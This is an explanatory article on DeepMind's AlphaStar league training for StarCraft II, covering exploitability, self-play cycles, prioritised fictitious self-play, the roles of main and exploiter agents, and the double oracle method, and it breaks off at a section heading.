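# Exploiter agents and league training in AlphaStar

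## What problem was AlphaStar's league meant to solve?

AlphaStar is a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built it, and in 2019 it became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the highest division of the game's official online ranking, without any simplification of the game. DeepMind trained it in a league, a growing collection of learning agents (neural networks that play the game) and frozen past copies of them. Each learning agent drew its opponents from this collection. Some agents trained to beat every opponent. Others, called exploiter agents, trained to find weaknesses in the rest, even with methods that would do badly against other opponents. The exploiters were meant to address a problem that can arise whenever a program learns by playing against itself, and that is severe in StarCraft.

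### The game and the program

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time game, so both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Competitive matches are usually between two players, each controlling one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for more workers, new buildings and technology, or an army. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game. Investing in the economy now allows a larger army later, provided the player survives until then. While managing all this, players must also control individual units in battle.

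StarCraft II players see only what their own units can see, so they have to scout, or send a unit to look, to find out what the other side is building. They need to know because an army that easily beats one kind of opponent may lose badly to another. DeepMind's January 2019 blog post, *AlphaStar*, compared the game to rock-paper-scissors because it has no single best strategy.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the technical account of the finished program. A game of StarCraft II lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. For each action, the program picks a type (build, move, attack and so on), the units to carry it out, a target, and when to look at the game again. This gives about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and the program gets feedback on them only when the game ends.

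AlphaStar makes these choices with a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action given what the agent has observed so far. The policy is a neural network, which DeepMind first trained to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games. This supervised agent already played better than 84% of ranked humans. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays a game and receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that tended to lead to wins more likely. The agent learns to do better against the opponents it actually plays, so choosing them is a large part of designing the training, and the league was designed to provide those opponents.

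A preliminary version of AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 each in December 2018. The final version, with tighter limits on its view of the map and the speed of its actions, was rated above 99.8% of ranked players with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues noted that the program played under anonymous accounts and that the games did not directly measure how it would fare against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weak points.

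### Winning often and being hard to exploit

That reservation concerns a quantity that game theorists call exploitability. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions needed to state it.

One-on-one StarCraft is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. A strategy is a complete way of playing, which may include random choices, so a trained policy is a strategy. The payoff u(a, b) is the average result of strategy a against strategy b, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. We also assume that the game is symmetric, with the same options on both sides. StarCraft's different races break this symmetry, but letting each strategy play both sides of every pairing restores it.

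The best response to a strategy is whatever does best against it, assuming that strategy stays fixed. There can also be a best response to a mixture of opponents, which reinforcement learning is meant to approximate. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, although it may require the players to randomise. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same average result, called the value of the game. If the game is also symmetric, that value is zero.

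The exploitability of a strategy, in the definition used in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), is the gap between the value of the game and the worst result the strategy can suffer. With a value of zero this becomes

e(s) = max over b of u(b, s)

or, in words, what the best possible opponent b wins on average against s. It cannot fall below zero, since an opponent can always copy s and break even. It equals zero exactly when s is an equilibrium strategy.

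A rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, the most an opponent can gain per round on average. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 per round. Mixing the three cannot do better than always playing paper. A player who plays each hand a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

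In a tournament against ten opponents, nine of whom always play scissors and one of whom always plays paper, the rock-heavy player gains 0.25 a round from each of the nine and loses 0.25 to the tenth, for an average of +0.2. The perfectly random player averages zero against the same ten. The rock-heavy player therefore ranks higher in this tournament, but a different set of opponents could reverse the ranking without changing either player's exploitability. The same arithmetic applies to StarCraft if one ignores draws, because a win rate of w corresponds to an average result of 2w − 1. An agent could win 99 games in 100 on the public ranking and still have an exploitability of at least 0.8 if a single strategy beats it nine times out of ten.

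The gap shows up in real programs. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 programs, most of them written for a tournament in the early 2000s, which play matches of 1,000 rounds and try to predict each other. One called Phasenbott won by 232 points a match on average, yet another program in the pool beat it by 112. High average returns don't require such a weakness. Greenberg, the strongest program, averaged 288 and lost by less than 4 to its worst opponent. Lanctot and colleagues also trained several learning algorithms separately against each program, and the resulting opponents could generally beat it by more than any program in the pool did. On average, the worst opponent in the pool revealed about three quarters of the exploitability that the trained opponents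 found, so testing only against existing opponents underestimates how exploitable a program is.

In poker, the best programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within a few hundredths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand of one another. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested several leading programs against an opponent that had access to their strategies and looked just one action ahead. The opponent won several big blinds per hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, so every program tested was more exploitable than that player. The opponent's winnings are lower bounds on exploitability, because a one-step search is far from a true best response. The competition had not revealed these weaknesses because its entrants were not looking for them.

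### Why self-play goes round in circles

The simplest way to give a learning agent opponents is self-play, which trains it against its own current version. The opponent is always available and always about as strong as the learner. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) works out when this is enough. Suppose each agent v has a strength f(v), and the result between agents v and w depends only on the difference f(v) − f(w). Such a game is transitive, and an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. Any opponent would do in principle, but a much weaker one teaches the agent very little because the agent wins whatever it tries. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the learner. It has worked very well in chess and Go.

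Self-play assumes that a version which beats the last one also beats all those before it. This can fail in a non-transitive game, where strategies beat each other in a circle. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that games of this general kind split mathematically into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and that in the cyclic part an agent's gains against some opponents exactly cancel its losses to others. Most games have both parts, so self-play can make steady progress on the transitive part while making none on the cyclic part.

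Rock-paper-scissors is a purely cyclic game. If self-play starts with an agent that always plays rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats its predecessor, so win rates against the previous version would suggest steady progress, but exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value, throughout. In its second *AlphaStar* post, which announced the finished program in October 2019, DeepMind described the agent as "chasing its tail" and attributed the problem to forgetting: as the agent gets better against its current self, it may lose the ability to beat an earlier version.

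The post illustrated the same thing with three Protoss units. Void Rays fly. Stalkers walk but can shoot at aircraft, and a mass of them defeats most air units, including Void Rays, according to the StarCraft Wiki. Comments on the game's balance in Blizzplanet's *StarCraft II Immortal vs Dragoon Differences* explained that Immortals are heavy ground units that overpower armoured targets such as Stalkers but are vulnerable to attack from the air. So, roughly, Stalkers beat Void Rays, Void Rays beat Immortals, and Immortals beat Stalkers, though numbers and skilful control can change any of these results.

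Unlike the moves in rock-paper-scissors, StarCraft strategies take practice. Playing Immortals well means getting the economy, buildings, timing and fighting right over thousands of actions. DeepMind argued that some strategies are easier to improve than others and that plain reinforcement learning concentrates on the easy ones. If Stalkers are easy, for example, an agent that has learned all three styles from human games gets good at Stalkers but stays clumsy with Immortals. Its Immortals then lose to its Stalkers, so it learns to use Immortals less. The agent thus abandons the right answer to its own favourite strategy, and because no version of it still plays Immortals competently, it never learns how to face an opponent who does. Vinyals and colleagues gave a similar example with ground and air units. An agent that has mastered ground units will do worse for a long time if it starts to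 build aircraft, so it is very unlikely to discover how to use them well by trial and error. This is why they started from human play and kept a penalty on straying from it.

Nobody knows how many cycles StarCraft contains, but Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) derived a lower bound in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. If each player can pass n bits of information to the other through moves before a win or a loss becomes impossible, one can construct about 2ⁿ strategies that identify themselves and then win or lose against each other in any chosen pattern, including one enormous cycle. For StarCraft, n is at least 36,000, even with games cut to ten minutes. The constructed strategies are artificial and weak, and no human would play them, so the figure is not a count of dangerous openings. Czarnecki and colleagues picture a game as a spinning top, with skill running up the axis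 and many cycles in the broad middle, and they expect few cycles among the strongest strategies. They were concerned that the middle can hinder learning algorithms more than people, because an algorithm may satisfy its training objective with a strategy that is very weak in other respects.

### Fictitious self-play and its limits

The natural way to keep an agent from forgetting is to keep training it against its old versions. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) built such a method from fictitious play, a game theory procedure dating back to 1951. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. DeepMind used the term "fictitious self-play" to mean training an agent against an even mixture of all its past versions.

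Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. If the first version plays rock, the best response is paper, as before. The next version faces a mixture of half rock and half paper, against which paper is still best. Scissors becomes the best response only once paper makes up more than two thirds of the history. The best response keeps changing, but each new version shifts the accumulated mixture less than the one before, and the mixture approaches one third of each move. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, although the newest version alone may still be as one-sided as ever.

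DeepMind reported in the October post that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft. The post gave no figures, but Vinyals and colleagues published a related comparison. They trained agents on one map, Protoss against Protoss, with no exploiters and a fixed amount of experience, and varied only the choice of opponents. They measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. They measured strength by Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

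| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Even mixture of past versions (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |

Keeping past versions of the agent as opponents reduced forgetting but produced a much weaker player. The gap might have narrowed with more training, but a test of fixed length cannot show whether it would have. One clear cause is that many past versions are so weak that the agent beats them nearly every time and learns almost nothing from those games.

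Training against an even mixture also gives too little weight to the opponents that matter most for exploitability. The finished league contained almost 900 snapshots (frozen copies). If one of them had a trick that beat the learner in every game, and the learner played all of them equally often, the trick would lower its average win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Almost any other improvement would raise the average more than learning to counter the trick. Vinyals and colleagues noted that exploits are strong but rare, that an agent trained against a uniform mixture could ignore them, and that pursuing a high mean win rate in a game like StarCraft may lead to policies that are easy to exploit. Part of their remedy was a scheme they named prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agents play more often against the opponents that tend to beat them.

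However, reweighting cannot help against a kind of opponent that is missing from the mixture. If no past version played Immortals well, for example, there is no such version to give more weight to. Balduzzi and colleagues made the general point that an observer who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is better. The cycle becomes apparent when someone plays scissors, so a training method has to generate unfamiliar opponents as well as beat familiar ones.

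### Training partners

DeepMind based its solution on how people practise. A StarCraft player who wants to improve may ask friends to train particular strategies with them. The friend tries to expose flaws in the player's game so that the player can work on them, rather than to become a strong player. In the league, main agents train to beat every other player, and DeepMind entered these agents on the public ranking. Exploiter agents train to expose flaws, with some targeting the main agents and others the league as a whole. Snapshots of the exploiters stay in the league as opponents that the main agents must learn to handle.

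An exploiter can do this job even if it is a poor player overall. It may rely on one odd opening that fails against anyone who expects it, giving it a low average win rate and a high exploitability of its own. Neither matters, because e(s) is a maximum over opponents, so a single opponent is enough to set it. If an exploiter beats a main agent in 70% of games, the main agent's exploitability is at least 0.4, whatever its record against everyone else. It is harder to interpret the result when an exploiter finds no way to win, because the main agent may have no serious weakness left or the exploiter may have missed one.

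## How did the league train its exploiters and main agents?

DeepMind trained twelve agents at the same time. Each one played matches continuously, learned from the results, and periodically added a snapshot of itself to the league. All twelve used the same kind of neural network and learning algorithm. According to Vinyals and colleagues, main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters differed in which opponents they trained against, when they made a snapshot, and how likely they were to be reset to the supervised agent. The main agents also received rewards for following strategies taken from human games.

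### Starting from human play

Every agent in the league began as a copy of the supervised agent for its race. DeepMind trained these supervised agents on 971,000 games played by people in the top 22% of the ranking. At each point in a game, training made the network more likely to choose the action the human had taken. DeepMind then trained the agents further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, which is close to the rating AlphaStar's Protoss agent eventually reached. In games between two Protoss players, this extra training raised the agent's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" computer player from 87% to 96%.

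Imitation served mainly to give the agents a variety of strategies, including ones too intricate to find by trial and error. In a 2020 thesis, David Choi of DeepMind, one of AlphaStar's lead authors, gave the example of the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. To use Banshees successfully against a poorly defended opponent, a player has to scout, put up several buildings, make the aircraft, research the cloaking technology, and then attack, cloak and retreat at the right moments. A player who leaves out any of these steps does worse than one who never tries the strategy.

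An agent trained to imitate human players starts reinforcement learning with some knowledge of human strategies. To keep reinforcement learning from destroying this knowledge, DeepMind penalized agents for departing from human play and rewarded them for following particular human strategies.

The penalty depended on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the agent's action probabilities differed from the supervised agent's. It was zero when the two matched exactly. An agent could still abandon human habits, but only where the extra wins outweighed the penalty.

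The rewards relied on the strategy statistic z, which DeepMind extracted from each recorded game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. The network received z as an extra input during imitation learning, so it learned how play varied with z. DeepMind set z to zero in 10% of cases so that the network could also play without being given a strategy.

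During league training, DeepMind gave the main agents a z drawn at random from the human games and rewarded them for following it. For the opening, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. Suppose z begins with a Pylon, a Gateway and a Cybernetics Core, which are all Protoss buildings, and the agent builds a Pylon, two Gateways and a Cybernetics Core. The edit distance is 1, because removing one Gateway makes the lists match. For the rest of the game, the reward depended on the Hamming distance, the number of entries on which two records differ. If the human made Stalkers and Immortals and the agent made Stalkers and Void Rays, the records differ on two entries, Immortals and Void Rays. Each reward was active with 25% probability, so winning remained the main goal.

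These rewards help keep an agent from abandoning Immortals because it plays them badly. If z includes Immortals, the agent is rewarded for building them even in a game it loses, so it keeps practising with them. The main agents also play one another, so when one follows an unusual z, its opponent practises against that strategy.

The exploiters always trained without the guidance of z, while the main agents trained with it in some games and without it in others, according to Huang, Wu and colleagues. They had built their own version of AlphaStar's league for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). The human starting point and the penalty applied to agents generally, and Vinyals and colleagues mentioned no exception for exploiters. An exploiter could therefore choose its own strategy, but it was penalized for actions the supervised agent was unlikely to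 take. The main agents also played without z on the public ranking and chose their own strategies there.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human data helped by adding one use of it at a time, in the same simplified setting they used to compare self-play methods.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the supervised agent | 1,020 |
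| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The human starting point made by far the largest difference. Without the penalty, though, reinforcement learning improved on plain imitation by only 84 points. The penalty added another 380 points, which in this rating model means winning about 72% of games against the version without it. The rewards for following z added 140 more. All of these agents were main agents, so we can't determine from this test whether the penalty helped exploiters find weaknesses or kept them from finding some.

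### Twelve agents and their computers

The league had twelve agents: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. DeepMind trained each agent for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for machine learning. Half of an agent's TPUs computed its actions in about 16,000 simultaneous matches, and the other half updated its network. About 4,200 ordinary processor cores per agent ran the game. Together, the twelve agents used 384 TPUs and played about 192,000 matches at a time, with exploiters accounting for three quarters of both.

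Few other groups could train on this scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source study modeled on AlphaStar's configuration, used a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. It generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from data at 1/30.

A central program, the coordinator, kept a table of estimated win rates between DeepMind's twelve agents and the snapshots. It used the table to arrange matches, and it reset exploiters when they were due for a reset. Additional computers played matches solely to keep the estimates up to date. Agents rarely met the opponents they beat easily, so without these extra matches an agent could forget how to beat one of them while the table still showed an easy win.

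Learning depended on a value function, a part of the network that predicts a game's result from its current state. When a game went better than predicted, the algorithm made the actions that led there more likely, and when it went worse, less likely. During training, DeepMind let the value function use the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. This made it easier to tell whether the agent's prospects had changed because of its own actions or because of something the opponent was doing out of sight. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. The part of the network that chose actions never received the opponent's observations, so the agents did not need them after training.

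Each match trained only the agent the coordinator had arranged it for. A programmer who rebuilt the league for another game explained the reason in *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, a post on the forum for the software library Ray. A main exploiter plays most of its matches against the main agent, often while the exploiter is still weak. In the programmer's first version, these matches trained both sides. The main agent learned strategies that beat the weak exploiter but would fail against better opponents, and the exploiter fell further behind. Training went better once each match updated only one agent. This is one person's experience with a different game, but it shows a danger in letting a main agent learn from every opponent.

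Main agents train against one another and against snapshots, not against exploiters that are still learning. They can therefore learn from an exploiter's discovery only after a snapshot of that exploiter has been added to the league.

### The rules for each type of agent

The table below gives the rules that Vinyals and colleagues published. A step is one observation of the game and the action that follows it.

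| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rewards for following z | In some games | None | None |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all snapshots, chosen by PFSP; 15% past main exploiters and forgotten versions of main agents | Current main agents, or snapshots of them while the current ones are too strong | All snapshots, chosen by PFSP |
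| When a snapshot joins the league | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | After beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps |
| Reset to the supervised agent | Never | After every snapshot | After a snapshot, with a probability of 25% |

Agents observed the game about every 0.37 seconds on average, so a ten-minute game took roughly 1,600 steps, and 2 × 10⁹ steps amounted to more than a million games. DeepMind processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, so that many steps took around half a day. A main exploiter could train for up to a day before it had to save a snapshot and start again.

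Because of the time limits, an exploiter's snapshot joins the league even if its search has failed. The limits may also have triggered most of the exploiter snapshots. At one snapshot every half day, the three main agents would produce about 260 in 44 days. If every exploiter used all its time, the six league exploiters would add about 530 and the three main exploiters about 130, for a total of roughly 920. The actual total was almost 900, so if all the agents learned at about the same speed, few exploiters can have finished long before their time ran out.

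### Choosing opponents by how hard they are to beat

Prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP, picks an opponent from the existing snapshots. Let x be the agent's estimated probability of beating a particular snapshot. The coordinator turns each x into a weight f(x), and an opponent's chance of being picked is its share of the total weight:

P(agent A plays B) = f(P(A beats B)) / Σ f(P(A beats C)), summed over every candidate C

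If f is the same for every opponent, this is ordinary fictitious self-play. DeepMind used two other choices. The default was

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

where p is a positive number. The weight is largest for opponents that always beat the agent and zero for opponents that it always beats. A higher p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative was

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

which is largest when the agent wins half the time and zero for opponents at either extreme. It suits an agent that needs opponents near its own level.

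Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 snapshots and 20% against one exploiter snapshot. With f_hard and p = 2, each of the 99 has a weight of (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, for a total of 0.2475. The exploiter has a weight of (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, so its share of the games is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.2475), or about 72%.

| Weighting | Weight of each ordinary snapshot | Weight of the exploiter | Exploiter's share of games |
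|---|---|---|---|
| Even sampling | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| f_var | 0.0475 | 0.16 | 3% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 14% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 72% |

The exploiter's share of games falls as the agent improves against it. If p is 2 and the other win rates stay the same, the exploiter gets about 50% of the games once the agent beats it half the time, 14% once the agent wins 80%, and 1% once the exploiter is no harder to beat than the other opponents. If the agent later forgets how to beat the exploiter and starts losing to it, the share rises again.

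In a larger league, the exploiter's share of the games is smaller. With 899 ordinary snapshots instead of 99, it would be about 22%, still around 200 times what even sampling would give. If the agent beat those 899 in 99% of games instead of 95%, the share would rise to about 88%, because the ordinary snapshots would have almost no weight. So an exploit takes up the most games when the agent is otherwise dominant, and several exploits that work at the same time split the games between them.

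The exponent therefore matters a good deal. Vinyals and colleagues did not specify p in their formula, but elsewhere they described the weights as proportional to the opponent's win rate, which corresponds to p = 1. An independent open-source version of the league, in DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses p = 2 for main agents and league exploiters, and f_var for main exploiters. It also uses f_var when a main agent is struggling in self-play. This fits DeepMind's description, but DeepMind's own settings may differ in some details.

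Vinyals and colleagues explained that f_hard shifts an agent from maximising its average result towards maximising its worst one. With a very high p, nearly all games would be against the hardest opponent, and only progress against that opponent would count. With a moderate p, the agent still practises against the others. The worst result covers only the league's snapshots, so it can be much better than the result against a true best response.

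### The main agents' three kinds of match

A main agent spent 35% of its matches in self-play, against the current main agents of all three races. These opponents were as new as the agent, so it kept learning quickly. In DI-engine's version, if the agent wins less than about 30% of its games against a current main agent, it plays a past version of that opponent instead. The coordinator uses f_var to pick the past version, which keeps the agent from wasting games on an opponent far beyond its level.

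PFSP supplied the next 50% of matches, with opponents drawn from every snapshot in the league. Vinyals and colleagues tested PFSP alone and mixed with self-play in the same simplified setting as before. PFSP alone reached an Elo of 1,273, better than fictitious self-play but well below plain self-play. An equal mixture of PFSP and self-play reached 1,540, slightly above plain self-play. The mixture also removed much of the forgetting, with its lowest win rate against past versions averaging 71%, 25 points higher than plain self-play's.

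The last 15% of matches checked for specific failures. DI-engine's version first checks whether any main exploiter snapshot beats the main agent in more than about 70% of games. If so, these matches are played against main exploiter snapshots, with the hardest ones most likely to be chosen. Otherwise, it looks for past versions of a main agent that the agent no longer beats reliably, using the same 70% threshold. If there are none, the matches become self-play.

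Under this arrangement, the main agent can play more games against a main exploiter's snapshot than against a league exploiter's, because a main exploiter's snapshot can appear in both the 50% and the 15%, while a league exploiter's appears only in the 50%. In the example above, a league exploiter would account for 72% of the PFSP matches, or about 36% of all the main agent's games. A main exploiter with the same record would also account for nearly all of the 15%, for a total of about half, provided the main agent was reliably beating the other main exploiters.

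The main agents were never reset to the supervised agent, so they kept what they had learned about old opponents unless later training overwrote it. The prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) matches were meant to catch this forgetting.

### The exploiters' searches

A main exploiter begins as a supervised agent. The supervised agents were rated between about 3,500 and 3,900 on the public ranking, while the finished main agents were rated around 6,000. If the exploiter lost every match, it could not learn from the results which actions were better. When its chance of beating a current main agent was below 20%, DeepMind therefore gave it easier opponents, which were snapshots of the main agents chosen with f_var.

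Suppose a new exploiter beats an early snapshot in 50% of games, a later one in 10%, and a recent one in 1%. The snapshots' weights are 0.25, 0.09 and about 0.01. The exploiter therefore plays roughly 71% of its matches against the early snapshot, 26% against the later one and 3% against the recent one. As it improves, the early snapshot becomes too easy and the matches shift towards newer ones, until the exploiter can win often enough against the current main agents.

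Published versions of this rule differ. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that exploiters used the easier opponents "half of the time, and if" they were winning less than 20%, which could mean either half or all of the matches played below that threshold. In DI-engine's version, an exploiter below the threshold always gets an easier opponent. The programmer on the Ray forum, who worked from both the article and DeepMind's released pseudocode, put the threshold at 10%.

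To finish before its time limit, a main exploiter had to beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games. A trick that worked only against the Protoss agent did not meet this condition, even if it won every time. The trick would still enter the league in the snapshot taken at the time limit, unless the exploiter had switched to another strategy by then. After every snapshot, DeepMind reset the main exploiter to the supervised agent. The exploiter lost the skill it had built up, but starting again from human play gave it a chance to find a different strategy.

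League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. They train against all the snapshots, including those of other exploiters, and can finish early only by beating every player in more than 70% of games. This is hard in a league with hundreds of members, because an exploiter may do well against most of them and still fall short against one. If it hasn't met the condition by the time limit, its snapshot joins the league anyway.

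After each snapshot, a league exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset, so it made four snapshots on average before starting again. About one run in eighteen lasted for more than ten snapshots. Unlike a main exploiter, it could develop a strategy over several days. When a freshly reset league exploiter lost to nearly every opponent, f_hard gave them all weights close to 1, so the sampling was almost even. As the exploiter learned to beat part of the league, f_hard shifted its matches towards the opponents that still beat it.

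### Following one exploit through the league

Suppose all three main agents have stopped building enough detectors, the units and buildings that reveal invisible enemies. The Terran main exploiter has just been reset to the supervised agent. It can already build Banshees and make them invisible because the human players it copied sometimes did so, but it loses to the current main agents almost every time.

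The coordinator matches the exploiter against older snapshots of the main agents. In some of these matches the exploiter happens to build Banshees, and it wins more often than the value function predicted. The learning algorithm makes the actions leading to Banshees more likely, and with practice the exploiter learns to attack earlier and retreat before its aircraft die. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to the current main agents. The main agents learn nothing from these matches, but their own training might fix the weakness by chance, and the exploiter would then have to find another one.

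If the main agents do not learn to stop the Banshee attack, the exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against all three, and a snapshot of it joins the league. DeepMind then resets the exploiter, but the snapshot no longer learns, so it keeps using the same attack even if the main agents change.

The main agents now begin to play against the Banshee snapshot. If the rest of the league is like the 99 ordinary snapshots in the example, and a main agent beats the Banshee snapshot only 20% of the time, roughly half of that agent's games are against invisible aircraft. Any action that helps the agent survive, such as building a detector near its workers or scouting for the buildings that Banshees require, then has a large effect on its results.

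The Banshee snapshot's share of the main agent's games falls quickly as the main agent learns to beat it. Under DI-engine's rules, the extra 15% stops going to the snapshot once the main agent wins more than about 30% of their games. At a win rate of 50%, the snapshot takes around a quarter of the main agent's games, all of them through PFSP, and at 80% it takes about 7%. The main agent also keeps playing the rest of the league. If it builds so many detectors that a simple ground attack starts to beat it, it faces the snapshots that use ground attacks more often. The training therefore favours ways of beating Banshees that do not leave the main agent much weaker against other strategies.

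Meanwhile, the exploiter has started again from the supervised agent. If it tries Banshees again, they no longer win as they did before, so training favors a different strategy. If the main agents' defense works only against the old attack's timing, a slightly different Banshee attack may succeed, and the exploiter's new snapshot will enter the league. If the main agents later stop building detectors, the original snapshot will start beating them again, and PFSP will bring it back into their training without an exploiter having to rediscover the attack.

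## Why should training against exploiters make an agent harder to exploit?

An agent's exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent would win against it. Nobody can calculate this for StarCraft, because nobody can search every way of playing. DeepMind could only observe how much the most successful opponent in the league L won against an agent s:

e_L(s) = max over b in L of u(b, s)

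This measured exploitability, e_L(s), cannot exceed the true value e(s), because the league contains only some of the possible opponents. The main agents train to lower e_L(s). The exploiters look for opponents that the league does not yet contain, and each success raises e_L(s) towards e(s), which the main agents must then lower again. The argument for exploiters is that many rounds of this should lower e(s) too. Game theorists have proved that a similar procedure works, but the proof requires conditions that the league only partly met.

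### When a strategy is missing

Suppose the agents in a league have learned to play only rock and scissors. Rock draws with itself and beats scissors, so an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of zero when measured against the league. Its true exploitability is 1, the worst possible value, because paper would beat it every time. More games against the same opponents, in any mix, cannot reveal this weakness.

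Now an exploiter tries paper. It beats the rock player in every game, its snapshot joins the league, and the measured exploitability of always playing rock rises from 0 to 1. The main agent can improve even before it learns to play paper. If it plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, an opponent playing paper gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per game on average, one playing rock also gains 1/3, and one playing scissors loses 2/3. The agent's exploitability has dropped from 1 to 1/3. Once it has also learned paper, it can play each hand a third of the time, which reduces its exploitability to zero.

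But the exploiter may be unable to learn to play paper, perhaps because it starts from a policy that never plays it and is penalized for straying from that policy. It can then at best draw against rock. Its snapshot adds nothing to the league, and rock's measured exploitability stays at zero while its true exploitability is 1. The league's results are the same as they would be if rock had no counter.

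Scissors looks useless in this league because it draws with itself and loses to rock. A training method might well drop it, even though it is the only hand that beats paper. Balduzzi and colleagues suggested that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually uncover any missing strategies, but in StarCraft that could take a very long time.

### Adding best responses until none is left

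Game theorists have proved that a procedure called the double oracle method works. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method and applied it to a robot that has to cross a building while hidden sensors watch for it. If the robot always takes the same path, the adversary will point a sensor at that path, so both sides do best by choosing at random among several options. In one example, the adversary could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions, and the solution gave four of these 32 options 99% of the probability.

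Listing every possible path would be hopeless in a large building. Finding the best path against a known distribution of sensors is a routine calculation, however, and the double oracle method needs only that:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side.
2. Solve the restricted game, meaning the game in which both sides may use only these strategies. The solution is an equilibrium mixture for each side.
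3. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, searching the full game this time.
4. Add these responses to the known strategies and repeat. Stop when neither side has a new best response.

When the method stops, no strategy in the full game beats either mixture, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of that game. Until then, a mixture's exploitability is exactly the amount that the best response to it in step 3 wins beyond the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, the method runs as follows.

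| Known strategies | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None that wins | 0 |

The exploitability does not fall until the last strategy arrives, which could take a very long time in a larger game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in some games with hidden information, the number of rounds the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the size of the game. This is a worst-case result, and the algorithm often finishes much earlier in practice.

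A round can even make the players easier to exploit. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, in which the second beats the first by 1 point and the third beats the second by 2. If both players know only the first strategy, each can lose 1 point. The method then adds the second strategy. Since it beats the first, both players use only the second in the new equilibrium, and each can now lose 2 points to the third, which neither has discovered. Playing the first strategy two thirds of the time and the second one third would have limited the loss to 2/3 of a point. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), there is no limit to how far exploitability can rise in this way before the method finishes.

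McAleer and colleagues ensured that exploitability never rises from one round to the next by changing how each player picks a mixture of its known strategies. The player chooses the mixture that does best against an opponent who may use any strategy in the full game. In large games, where nobody can compute this mixture exactly, they keep training a single opponent against the mixture while the mixture adapts to that opponent.

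AlphaStar's main exploiters also train against an opponent that keeps changing, but a main agent starts learning to counter an exploit only after a snapshot of the exploiter joins the league. Until then, nothing prevents the main agent from becoming more exploitable, and its results against existing snapshots would not show this.

### Learning the responses

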